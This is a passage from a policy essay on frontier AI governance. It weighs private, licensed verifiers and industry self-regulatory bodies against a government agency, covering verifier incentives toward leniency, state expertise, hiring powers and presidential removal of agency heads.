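Critics of these plans argue that private oversight works only if the state can end it. Hadfield and Freedman write that the power to grant and withdraw a licence distinguishes accredited oversight from self-regulation. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from each of five developers. If it fails one of them, it loses that customer and keeps $40 million. If it is lenient, it keeps all $50 million unless the state finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses everything. On average, the verifier earns more by being strict only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent, and it always earns more by being lenient if the state cannot revoke its licence.

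The state also needs enough expertise to recognise leniency. Thomas objects to regulatory markets for this reason, because a government that wanted to check the verifiers' results would have to run its own tests and duplicate much of their work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation draws a different conclusion in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It argues that because a private market for AI assurance does not yet exist, the government should do the checking first and hand it over gradually if good private verifiers appear. It adds that private assurers can never replace the government's authority to act when they fail. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, likewise sees only a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies.

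Supporters of an industry body reply that a state without its own experts has to start by relying on the industry's. Thomas concedes that Congress could let a public agency pay market salaries, collect fees from companies and change its rules quickly. But he says Congress has never given a public regulator all these powers, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations in finance and energy. An industry body may therefore be more useful even if a public agency would be better, because the industry body can hire experts this year and Congress may never fund the agency.

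Khan doubts that the state has to depend on the industry. There are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be more independent than a market of private assessors and quicker to set up. OpenAI wants CAISI to have special hiring powers and competitive pay. If Congress granted these, much of the case for starting with a private body would disappear. Otherwise, officials would have to borrow engineers from the companies, and would need at least a small staff of their own to judge what those engineers told them.

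Even an expert agency may not be independent of the president. Thomas points out that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore wants a private board whose members the president cannot remove, and legal limits on how far the supervising agency can rewrite the board's rules. These protections would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked, which the secret standards of 2026 made a plausible danger. But the agency must still be able to overrule a board that protects the companies it regulates, and a president who controls the agency could misuse that power too.
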